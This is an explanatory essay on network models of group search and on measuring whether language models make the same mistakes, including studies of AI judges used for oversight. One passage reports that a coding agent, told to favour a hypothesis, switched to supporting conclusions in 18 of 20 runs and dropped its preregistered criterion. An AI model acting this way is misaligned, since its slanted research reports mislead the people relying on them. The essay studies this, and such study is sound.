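Research is often a search through a large number of possible designs, most of which nobody has tried. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007, and *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) describes and adapts their model. Each solution is a string of zeros and ones. With 20 digits, there are more than a million solutions. Each digit's contribution to the solution's quality depends on some of the other digits, so changing it may improve one solution and worsen another. This creates a landscape with many peaks. An agent that improves its solution one digit at a time will reach the top of the nearest peak and stop, even if another is much higher.

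The agents in Lazer and Friedman's model copy the best solution among their neighbours if it beats their own. Otherwise they change one digit of their own solution at random and keep the change if it helps. In a complete network, everyone soon copies the best early solution and gathers around the same peak. Agents who see only a few neighbours take longer to gather and explore more peaks on the way. The sparse network has worse solutions at first but better ones in the end.

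In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts gave a search problem of this type to human volunteers in eight different networks and found the opposite. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) quotes their finding that "efficient networks perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks", where an efficient network is one that spreads information quickly. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), however, lists the experiment among those in which limiting information helped.

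Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results by changing how agents copy. They simulated 100 agents in ten networks. In some groups, agents followed Lazer and Friedman's rule and considered the best solution among a few neighbours. In others, they considered the most common solution among their neighbours. Under both rules, agents switched only if that solution was better than their own. Groups performed better in sparse networks when agents copied the best solution, and in dense networks when they copied the most common one.

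Copying the best solution makes a group converge quickly, so a network that slows the spread of solutions helps. Copying the most common solution is already slow, because a new discovery starts out rare and few agents adopt it at first. In that case, a dense network helps good solutions spread before the search ends. On difficult problems, agents who copied the most common solution among just three neighbours got the best results.

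Barkoczi and Galesic did not know what rule Mason and Watts's volunteers had followed, but they point out that the volunteers were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their three neighbours had it, which resembles the second rule. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) also fits the explanation. It reports 16 data-science competitions in which participants adopted only solutions better than their own, and the groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions.

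Akçakır and colleagues also distinguish copying a solution from asking for help with one's own. In their model, each of 16 agents has one of 100 skills, which determines which nearby solutions it can see. An agent copies by moving to its best neighbour's position, and collaborates by staying where it is and finding out which solutions its neighbours' skills would reveal from there. A sparse network did better than the complete network when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated.

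In difficult landscapes, the best solution found by groups that mostly copied was worse than the best found by agents who never communicated. Copying did raise the average, because the weaker agents caught up. Collaboration improved on the best solution that separate agents found, but only when neighbours had different skills, since two agents with the same skill see the same options and can't show each other anything new.

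### Transient diversity as a general principle

In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Paul Smaldino and colleagues review experiments and several families of models to try to bring these results together. They argue that many ways of improving a group's final answer work by keeping its members' solutions different for longer. Some act on individuals, for example by making them slower to change their minds. Others make communication noisy or limit who can talk to whom. All of them take more time. The exceptions to this principle are mainly problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members have conflicting incentives.

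This helps explain why Lazer and Friedman disagree with Mason and Watts. A sparse network is only one source of diversity, and a group with another source may not need it. Mason and Watts's volunteers explored more in the efficient networks than in the inefficient ones.

The principle is hard to test because it leaves open how much diversity a group needs and how long that diversity should last. Almost any structure that works can be described afterwards as having had the right amount. In Zollman's model, stubborn agents in sparse networks can have too much diversity for the time available, but how much is too much depends on the problem, and a group usually does not know in advance how hard its problem is.

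A small change in how agents copy one another may be enough to improve a group's solutions. In her own simulations, Wu compared Lazer and Friedman's agents with agents who copy a randomly chosen neighbour among those doing better than themselves. Every move is still an improvement, but the agents do not all rush to the same solution. These agents were slower at first but ended up with better solutions, and they did well even in dense networks. The result held in every setting where agents copied less often than every round. When they copied every round, they sometimes had too little time to explore a solution before leaving it.

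When Wu mixed the two kinds of agent, those that copied the best did well early on and also benefited from what the others found later. A self-interested agent would therefore rather let others explore. Kummerfeld and Zollman's model has the same problem, because each explorer bears the loss from trying options that look worse, while the whole group gains from the results.

### Sharing evidence and sharing conclusions

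Agents in the Bala–Goyal model share their raw results, so when agent 2 reports 460 successes in 1,000 trials, its neighbours can work out how much weight to give that evidence. If it reported only that it had switched to the old drug, they could not tell whether it had 460 successes or 499, or whether it had run any trials at all.

Economists have studied what happens when people see only each other's decisions. Zollman's overview explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue marbles and one red, after the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two red marbles. With your draw, that makes three of each colour or four red and two blue, so you should say "red" as well. The third person would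 have said "red" whatever they drew, so their announcement gives you almost no information.

Everyone after you reasons in the same way. This is an information cascade, and it can settle on the wrong colour even if nobody is careless and the group's marbles together point clearly to the right one. The information in the later draws is lost because the announcements do not reveal it. If people showed their marbles instead, each new draw would count in full.

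A cascade can break if someone has private evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier announcements. Zollman notes that groups eventually reach the right answer if there is always some chance of such evidence. In experiments, people sometimes ignore the others and rely on their own draw, which helps everyone who announces after them.

Pressure to conform makes announcements even less informative. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses a model by Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams in which people share opinions but also like to agree with their neighbours. Their stated opinions were more reliable in a ring, where each person had few neighbours to please, and particularly uninformative in a star, where everyone was linked to one central person. Conformity does less harm when the opinions people conform to rest on independent evidence, for the reason Condorcet gave for trusting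 majority votes.

### From scientists to AI models

Information passes between AI models in several ways, and each has a different counterpart in the models of science.

| Channel | What it passes on | Nearest counterpart in the models of science |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Everything the first model learned, including its mistakes | Agents that start with the same belief |
| Distillation | The teacher's answers | Copying a neighbour's solution |
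| Common training text | The same facts, arguments and misconceptions | A royal family that everyone can see |
| Common tests | Scores that decide which version a developer keeps | The measure by which all agents judge success |
| Exchanged answers | Conclusions, often with reasons | Announcements in a cascade |

Zollman's agents give each other batches of new results, which AI models don't normally get from training text, a teacher model's answers or test scores. Training text does contain reports of real experiments, but when two models are trained on the same reports, the second adds no evidence to the first. A teacher model's answer may rest on good evidence, but the student model receives only the answer. Test scores are real results, but only about the questions on the test, and the test's flaws affect every developer who uses it.

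The channels also differ in how easily someone can close them. An operator can stop agents from seeing one another's answers by changing a setting, but the agents will still have the weights, teachers or text they already share. Zollman's advice about sparse networks therefore applies directly to only one of the five channels. There is some evidence that network structure matters in that channel. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, finds that many effects of network structure in human groups also appear in groups of language models, and *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists dense communication as one cause of premature agreement.

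The comparison with scientists is weakest on starting beliefs. Zollman drew his agents' beliefs at random, so at least one was nearly always willing to test the new drug. If all four agents in the worked example had begun at 0.49, nobody would have tested it, and no arrangement of links could have helped. If all four had begun at 0.55, the ring would still have kept agent 4 willing to test the drug, with a final belief of 0.52. Agent 4 would then have differed from the others only in the results it had seen.

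Many AI models also lack this second source of difference, because they answer questions from memory and run no experiments to draw new samples. Several such models can discuss a question for many rounds without collecting new evidence. The discussion may still help, since one model can point out a fact or a step that another missed, much as neighbours do in Akçakır and colleagues' model. But this works only if the models notice different things, so the benefit depends on error diversity that already exists.

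The Bala–Goyal model better suits AI agents that produce new results by running code, training small models or looking things up. If a few agents compared two training methods whose results differ by a fraction of a percentage point, and each had only a few noisy runs, they would face the kind of hard problem on which Rosenstock and colleagues found an effect. Unlike a community of scientists, such a team has an operator who can assign some agents to the method that looks worse, with no career concerns to overcome, and can require all of them to report raw results as well as conclusions.

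Even then, the model covers only errors that come from bad luck. Its agents all interpret their evidence correctly, so more testing eventually corrects them. Suppose instead that they all rely on a faulty measurement, which records success 49.9% of the time for a drug that works 50.1% of the time. The better drug then looks like a worse one, and the odds they give that it is better fall by about 0.8% with an average batch of results. Every connected network will eventually abandon the drug, though sparse ones will take longer. AI agents that judge their experiments by the same flawed benchmark, or misread the results in the same way, have the same problem however the operator links them.

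## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

To find out whether two models make the same mistakes, an evaluator gives both the same questions, each with a known correct answer, and excludes the questions that both got right. The evaluator then counts the joint failures, which are questions both models got wrong, and how many of these are shared wrong answers, where both gave the same incorrect answer.

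A faulty grader can make models appear to fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first scored answers with a program that picked out the first letter, which misread models that wrote long answers. Correcting this changed one Llama model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so asking each question only once can make a random error look like a consistent one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked each model every question five times. For each pair of models, they compared every answer from one with every answer from the other, giving up to 25 comparisons per question.

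How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models' errors are independent, both models are right on 81% of questions when each is 90% accurate, but on only 25% when each is 50% accurate. The more accurate pair agrees far more often, although neither pair shares more errors than expected by chance.

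### Four measures on ten questions

Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | D | C | A | B |
| Model X | A | C | B | D | A | B | A | B | D | C |
| Model Y | A | C | B | D | A | C | D | B | D | D |

Both models are right on questions 1 to 5, only X is right on question 6, and only Y is right on question 7. Both miss questions 8, 9 and 10, and their wrong answers match on 8 and 9. Each model is 60% accurate, and they give the same answer to seven of the ten questions.

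The simplest measure is agreement when both models are wrong, the share of joint failures where their wrong answers match. Here it is two out of three, or 0.67. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, the share would be 0.33. This measure does not reflect how often the models fail together. If they both missed only three questions out of 10,000 and matched on two of them, it would still be 0.67.

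Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies:

error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

X and Y are both right or both wrong on eight of the ten questions, a share of 0.80. Independent models with 60% accuracy would both be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%, so the expected share is 0.52. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models are always right or wrong together. When two models are equally accurate, as here, the score equals the correlation ρ between their errors. One weakness of error consistency is that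 it counts question 10 as agreement, although the models chose different wrong options.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It has the same form as error consistency, but it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For every question, the evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is how often two independent models would match if each put the same average probability on the correct option as the corresponding real model and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

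If X and Y each give 100% to their chosen answer on every question, their observed agreement is 0.7. Their expected agreement is 0.413, the sum of 0.6 × 0.6 for matching on the correct option and 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 for matching on a wrong one. CAPA is then 0.49. Now suppose that on question 10, X gave 45% to C and 40% to D, Y gave 40% to C and 45% to D, and both gave 10% to the correct option and 5% to the remaining one. Their answers still differ, but CAPA rises to 0.54 because both gave most of their probability to the same two options.

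Because CAPA uses probabilities, two identical copies of a model can score 0. This happens if the model gives 50% to each option of every yes/no question, since answers drawn from the two copies would match only half the time, as expected by chance. That score is sensible for predicting whether sampled answers will match, but it would be misleading as a test of whether two models are the same.

Tieman and Markou's measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement, leaves out only the questions that both models got right. X and Y share a wrong answer on two of the remaining five, so the score is 0.4. It is the product of two parts:

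correlated wrong-answer agreement = joint failure × error agreement

Joint failure is the number of questions both models missed divided by the number that at least one missed, here 3/5. Error agreement is the share of the questions both missed on which they gave the same wrong answer, here 2/3. Questions 6 and 7 lower joint failure because only one model missed each, so the other could have exposed the mistake.

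Independent models would sometimes share a wrong answer too. Two models with 60% accuracy each would both fail on 25% of the questions that at least one of them missed. If they then chose among the three wrong options at random, the expected score would be 0.08. But models choose some wrong options more often than others, so Tieman and Markou estimate the chance of a match from the answers of other models that missed the same question. If those models' answers matched half of the time, the expected score would rise to 0.125.

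| Measure | Questions it covers | Different wrong answers count as | Score for X and Y | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 8–10 | Disagreement | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Error consistency | 1–10 | Agreement | 0.58 | 0 |
| CAPA, if both are certain | 1–10 | Disagreement | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correlated wrong-answer agreement | 6–10 | Disagreement | 0.40 | 0.08 |

All four measures need many questions when models are accurate. Two models that are right 95% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, will both fail on about 26 questions in 1,000. A test of 200 questions would yield about five joint failures, too few to measure how often the wrong answers match.

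### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. The first came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Random choices among the wrong options would match 12.7% of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time on average, and every pair of models exceeded the chance level. The second set, from HELM, covered 71 models from 15 companies on 14,042 questions with four options. Wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

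These chance levels assume that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* points out more broadly that the amount of excess agreement depends on the null model and on which models and questions a study includes.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. People rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations, and a model's error was its rating minus the human one. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the estimated correlation between errors was 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from measuring every model against the same human ratings, just as Spiro's forecasting study measured every model against the same outcomes.

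A regression then estimated how much shared features add to the agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a network architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy made a bigger difference. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts that they match on 60% of their joint failures. This rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The corresponding figures on the Hugging Face data are 40%, 45% and 39%.

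The regression left much unexplained, including the near-identical errors of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions (roughly 3,100), and they gave different wrong answers to only about four of those.

More recent tests also find that errors are only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. Chen compared 15 models from nine families. On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

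### Why accurate models share more errors

Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and error similarity using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that fine-tuning and distillation within a company could not explain the results. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors on both benchmarks tested. This evidence is only partly independent of Kim and colleagues' findings, because both studies used results from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

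The link can disappear if a measure does not correct for chance. Kim and colleagues repeated their Hugging Face regression with the uncorrected form of correlated wrong-answer agreement, which is how often two models agree when at least one is wrong. The regression predicts about 26% agreement both for two strong models and for two weak ones. But two independent models that are each wrong 60% of the time would both fail on 43% of the questions that at least one missed, compared with 18% for models that are each wrong 30% of the time. The strong pair therefore exceeds chance by more, even though the two pairs have equal scores.

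In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested much newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better on 400 items from RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

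A higher correlation does not mean more joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula to separate the effect of correlation from that of accuracy. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and error correlation ρ, then

joint failure rate = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Based on the averages from Hossain and colleagues' test, two of the newer models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, and two of the open-weight models on about 16%. But checking a model's answer against another from the same group is less useful for the newer models, because when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the open-weight models.

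The formula also explains why pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. With one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activations, cross-family pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose slightly. If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces joint failures to 6.8%.

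One possible reason stronger models share more of their errors is that they guess less. Weak models make many scattered mistakes, and as training removes these, misconceptions common to many models make up more of the remaining errors. The correlation between models' errors would then rise even if strong models had no more misconceptions in common than weak ones.

Another possible explanation is that strong models miss only the hard or misleading questions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct, so better models may prefer them. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the frontier models' errors hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. However, they measured difficulty by how well the open-weight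 models did. Those models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors, so the adjustment could hardly have made a difference.

Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models both give the true answer to those ten. On the other questions, the models err independently, and each has three equally likely wrong options. If each model is wrong on 30% of those other questions, their answers will match on about 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is wrong on only 3%, the figure rises to about 95%, because nearly all the questions where both are marked wrong are the ten with a faulty key. An evaluator who finds that two very accurate models share most of their errors should first check the shared errors by hand.

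Similar training is another possible explanation. Tieman and Markou suspect that training data, architectures and methods have converged, and that some models have learned from others' outputs. Architecture alone probably doesn't explain the trend. Goel and colleagues looked at models that use Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not add much diversity. They also found a stronger trend among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

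Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weight models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and used each with two prompts. The mean error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 items, so the result is weak evidence about the far longer training that frontier models go through.

How accurate two models are may matter less than whether they are similarly accurate. In Kim and colleagues' regression, models of unequal accuracy shared fewer errors than their separate accuracies would predict. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models, which fits this. Unequal error rates limit how high a correlation can be, but for the average error rates in that test, 11% and 34%, the limit is 0.49, well above the observed 0.07.

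A second dataset in the same study also suggests that accuracy alone does not explain how strongly models' errors correlate. On 300 items about the safety of responses, the three models from different companies were right only 71% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.60. Some of these errors may be cases where the models agreed with each other but not with the people who labelled the data. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the stronger correlation.

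### Groups of more than two models

Each of these measures can be averaged over the pairs in a group, but the average does not show how many models fail on the same question. Chen proves that the models' accuracies and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose two groups of three models each answer four yes/no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
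|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that fail in the first group | None | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Models that fail in the second group | All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In both groups, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one, so the accuracies and pairwise correlations are identical. In the first group, at least one model is right on every question, so a checker that always recognizes a correct answer would get all four questions right, but a majority vote would get only one right. In the second group, all the models fail on question 1 and the majority is right on the other three, so either method would get three right. An evaluator therefore needs to count how often the whole group fails under the rule that will combine the answers.

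Chen examined 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Because the count is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but its lower end is still above the prediction.

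The format of the questions also affects whether a test reveals failures that all the models share. When models had to write their own answers to a set of graduate-level science questions instead of choosing among options, all of them failed on 12.7%, according to a panel of five AI judges. Multiple choice can hide such failures because some models may guess correctly. If 67 models all guessed among four options, the chance that none of them would pick the right one is less than one in 100 million. Questions that models cannot answer by guessing are therefore better for finding shared gaps in knowledge.

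### Estimating shared error without an answer key

Once models are in use, the questions they are asked usually have no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without one. An evaluator gives two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower limit on how often the models agree on a false claim.

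The limit can be far too low because the check finds nothing when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, since those answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' written answers. It would catch almost none if developers had trained the models to answer such pairs consistently, however often the models were wrong.

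Tieman and Markou instead estimate similarity from ordinary chat responses. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. Texts that share many patterns compress better together because the compression program can store those patterns once. They then removed the part of this improvement that response length and character frequencies would explain.

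Model pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, after accounting for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average correlations were modest, between −0.11 and −0.34 depending on the version of the measure and how the researchers measured meaning. Correlations of this size may be enough to help choose models for a vote, which Tieman and Markou also tried, but not to show that a given pair makes independent errors.

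### A test on open-ended research

Unlike benchmark questions, which have one correct answer, research questions often allow many defensible methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two AI coding agents a task that 73 teams of human researchers had already done. The teams had all used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, but their estimates varied widely. The agents, Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.7) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5), each did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs.

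The agents varied in their methods. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. The researchers coded each analysis by 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include, and measured the overlap between two analyses as the share of choices made in either that appeared in both. The median overlap was 0.45 among the human analyses and about the same among Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's. The two agents, which come from different companies, overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

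The two agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The clearest exception was a scale combining several social policy questions, where both agents differed from the human estimates in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration here, so this may not be a shared error, but a shared habit of choosing similar questions could produce one.

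The researchers then told the agents to select, from defensible approaches, the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. But Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. It had mostly stopped applying a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support. It quoted such a rule in 10 of its 20 conclusions before the instruction and in only 2 afterwards.

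An evaluator who compared only the methods or the estimates would have missed this change. The 18 runs still used varied methods, but one instruction had pushed them towards the same conclusion, so their agreement was weak evidence for the hypothesis. Under the same instruction, the number of Codex runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from three to five. Someone who ran both agents would have seen them disagree, although two agents on one research question are too few to show how often that would happen.

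## Choosing what counts as independent

A null model is an assumption about how independent models behave. Measures of shared error use one to predict how often two models would agree if they were independent, then compare that prediction with how often they actually agree. The null models behind error consistency, CAPA, and the chance levels in Kim et al. all treat every question as equally hard.

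Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that agreement counts as excess only relative to a null model and to the AI models and questions studied. The same answers can therefore look like strong evidence of shared error or like no evidence. Their paper re-examines data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also co-wrote.

### How difficulty imitates shared error

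Suppose two models with nothing in common answer 1,000 questions. Half of the questions are easy, and each model gets 10% of them wrong. The other half are hard, and each model gets 70% wrong. Within each half, the models' errors are independent.

| | 500 easy questions | 500 hard questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Joint failures | 5 | 245 | 250 |
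| Joint failures expected from the error rate in that column | 5 | 245 | 160 |

Two models are each wrong on 40% of the questions. An evaluator who ignores difficulty would expect both to fail on 16% of the questions if their errors were independent, but both fail on 25%, which gives an error correlation of 0.375. An evaluator who looks at the easy and hard halves separately finds no more shared failures in either half than independence predicts.

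Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to back one another up. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of why such versions fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the theory starts from the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, which varies between inputs. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of this probability squared, which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the probability across inputs. In the example, this is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Independent teams will therefore produce correlated failures whenever some inputs are harder than others.

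### Allowing for difficulty

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, estimates how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Jo and colleagues use this version:

probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + b)

θ is the model's ability, and b is how easy the question is, so a hard question has a low b. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

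| Question | a | b | Right answers at ability 0 | Right answers at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Hard | 1 | −2 | 2% | 16% |
| Poorly discriminating | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 58% |

After fitting these numbers to all the answers, the evaluator scores each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the predicted probability to get a residual. Any correlation between two models' residuals is agreement that ability and difficulty do not explain. If two models of ability 1 both miss the ordinary question, their residuals are both −0.84, and the product of 0.71 adds a lot to the correlation. If they both miss the hard question, the product is only about 0.03.

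In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues compared four null models on the HELM and Hugging Face results that Kim and colleagues had used. One null model came from Kim and colleagues and another from Goel and colleagues. The third was an item response model that gave all questions the same difficulty, and the fourth let difficulty vary. The first three left clear positive correlations between the AI models. The fourth left smaller correlations, which almost disappeared on HELM. On Hugging Face, groups of AI models still had correlated residuals.

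The main version of the experiment treated each combination of a question and an answer option as a separate item, so that the null model could also account for tempting wrong options. Using whole questions as items made no significant difference.

Fitting difficulty to the same answers can also remove too much correlation. When each question has its own fitted difficulty, the residuals on that question roughly cancel out across the models, so the average correlation between models is negative even if they are independent. With HELM's 71 models this average is only about −1/70, but with three models it is about −1/2. An evaluator who fits difficulty to three models could therefore conclude that independent errors offset one another.

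Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, avoid this by estimating a question's difficulty without using the two models being compared. They tested 18 models from six families, so for each pair, difficulty is the share of the other 16 models that missed the question. A regression then estimates how often each of the two models fails at that level of difficulty. Suppose four of the 16 missed a question, and at that level one model fails 20% of the time and the other 30%. If the two were independent, both would fail on 6% of such questions, so any joint failures above that rate are excess.

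Kuai and colleagues still found statistically significant excess failures. The more of these two models shared, the more they tended to overrate each other's answers on separate questions. The correlation was 0.51, and it was 0.44 on a mathematics benchmark with a different answer format.

However, the difficulty estimate is rough because it rests on only 16 models. Questions that the same number of them missed may still differ in difficulty, and those differences would look like dependence between the two models.

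Kuai and colleagues also give joint failures on easy questions more weight, reasoning that two capable models should get them right. A question that all 16 other models missed gets no weight. This usefully excludes questions with a wrong answer key, but it also excludes misconceptions that all the models share.

### How the choice of models and questions changes the result

Changing the mix of questions can change the correlation between two models' errors even if the models stay the same. If 90% of the questions in the earlier example were easy, the error correlation would be 0.24 instead of 0.375. If all the questions were easy or all were hard, it would be zero.

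The choice of models also affects how much excess agreement an evaluator finds. Suppose five fine-tunes of one base model all miss the same 100 questions out of 1,000 and get the rest right. If the evaluator tests only these five, the 100 questions look impossibly hard and the other 900 look trivially easy. Difficulty then seems to explain every answer, so the evaluator finds no excess agreement, even though the five models make exactly the same mistakes.

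If we now add 45 unrelated models that are each right on 80% of the questions, including 80% of those 100, then on average 72% of the 50 models get each of the 100 questions right, compared with 82% for the other questions. The 100 questions now look only slightly harder than the rest, so difficulty no longer plausibly explains why all five fine-tunes missed every one of them.

Jo and colleagues found this problem in their second experiment. When the models were very similar, the fitting procedure accounted for their agreement by estimating that questions were extremely easy or hard, and it missed the true correlation. The estimates were therefore least reliable when the models did share their errors. Adding more varied models made them more reliable.

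When many models or questions are alike, very different estimates of ability and difficulty can fit the answers almost equally well. The paper also proves an upper limit on how far estimates that fit almost as well as the best ones can differ from them. The limit depends on how varied the models and questions are along the dimension in which they vary least. Quadrupling the paper's measure of this variety halves the limit.

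Adding models helps only if they do not share the same error. If the 45 new models had learned the same misconceptions as the five fine-tunes, the 100 questions would look hard again. Similarly, an item response model fitted to Chen's 67 models would treat the 17 competition mathematics problems they all missed as very hard, whether the problems are hard or the models all lack the same piece of knowledge. Answers from people, or from a model with a very different training history, would help to show which explanation is right.

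A few unusual models can also create most of the excess. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested 24 models against null models in which each model has a single skill. It presented the answer options in four orders and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right all four times. The errors had more structure than one skill could explain. But one model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose option A in 90% of its guesses, and two pairs of models were near-duplicates. Without Llama-3.2-1B and one model from each pair, the remaining structure could easily have been due to chance.

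The two near-duplicates had the most strongly correlated residuals of all 276 pairs of models. This suggests that item response theory can find closely related models when the rest of the population is varied enough. However, the overall finding depended on the scoring rule. The results supported no conclusion when a question counted as correct if the model got it right in at least one, two or three of the four orders.

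### Why the data cannot choose the null model

Adding difficulty makes the null model more flexible. An evaluator could go further and give each model separate abilities in skills such as mathematics, law and reading. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can explain away any agreement.

Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on a question, from all right to all wrong. If we sort the questions into types by pattern, each model is always right or always wrong within a type, so there is no variation left to correlate. The models are then "independent" once the type of question is known, even if they are copies of one another. The same argument works for more models.

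Jo and colleagues also fitted item response models with up to 64 separate abilities. As they added abilities, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero in both datasets.

Repeated answers from a single model can look independent if their shared error is subtracted first. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of quantities that can differ by many powers of ten. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors in its repeated answers were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. These low correlations are misleading because averaging the answers would not remove the error that was subtracted.

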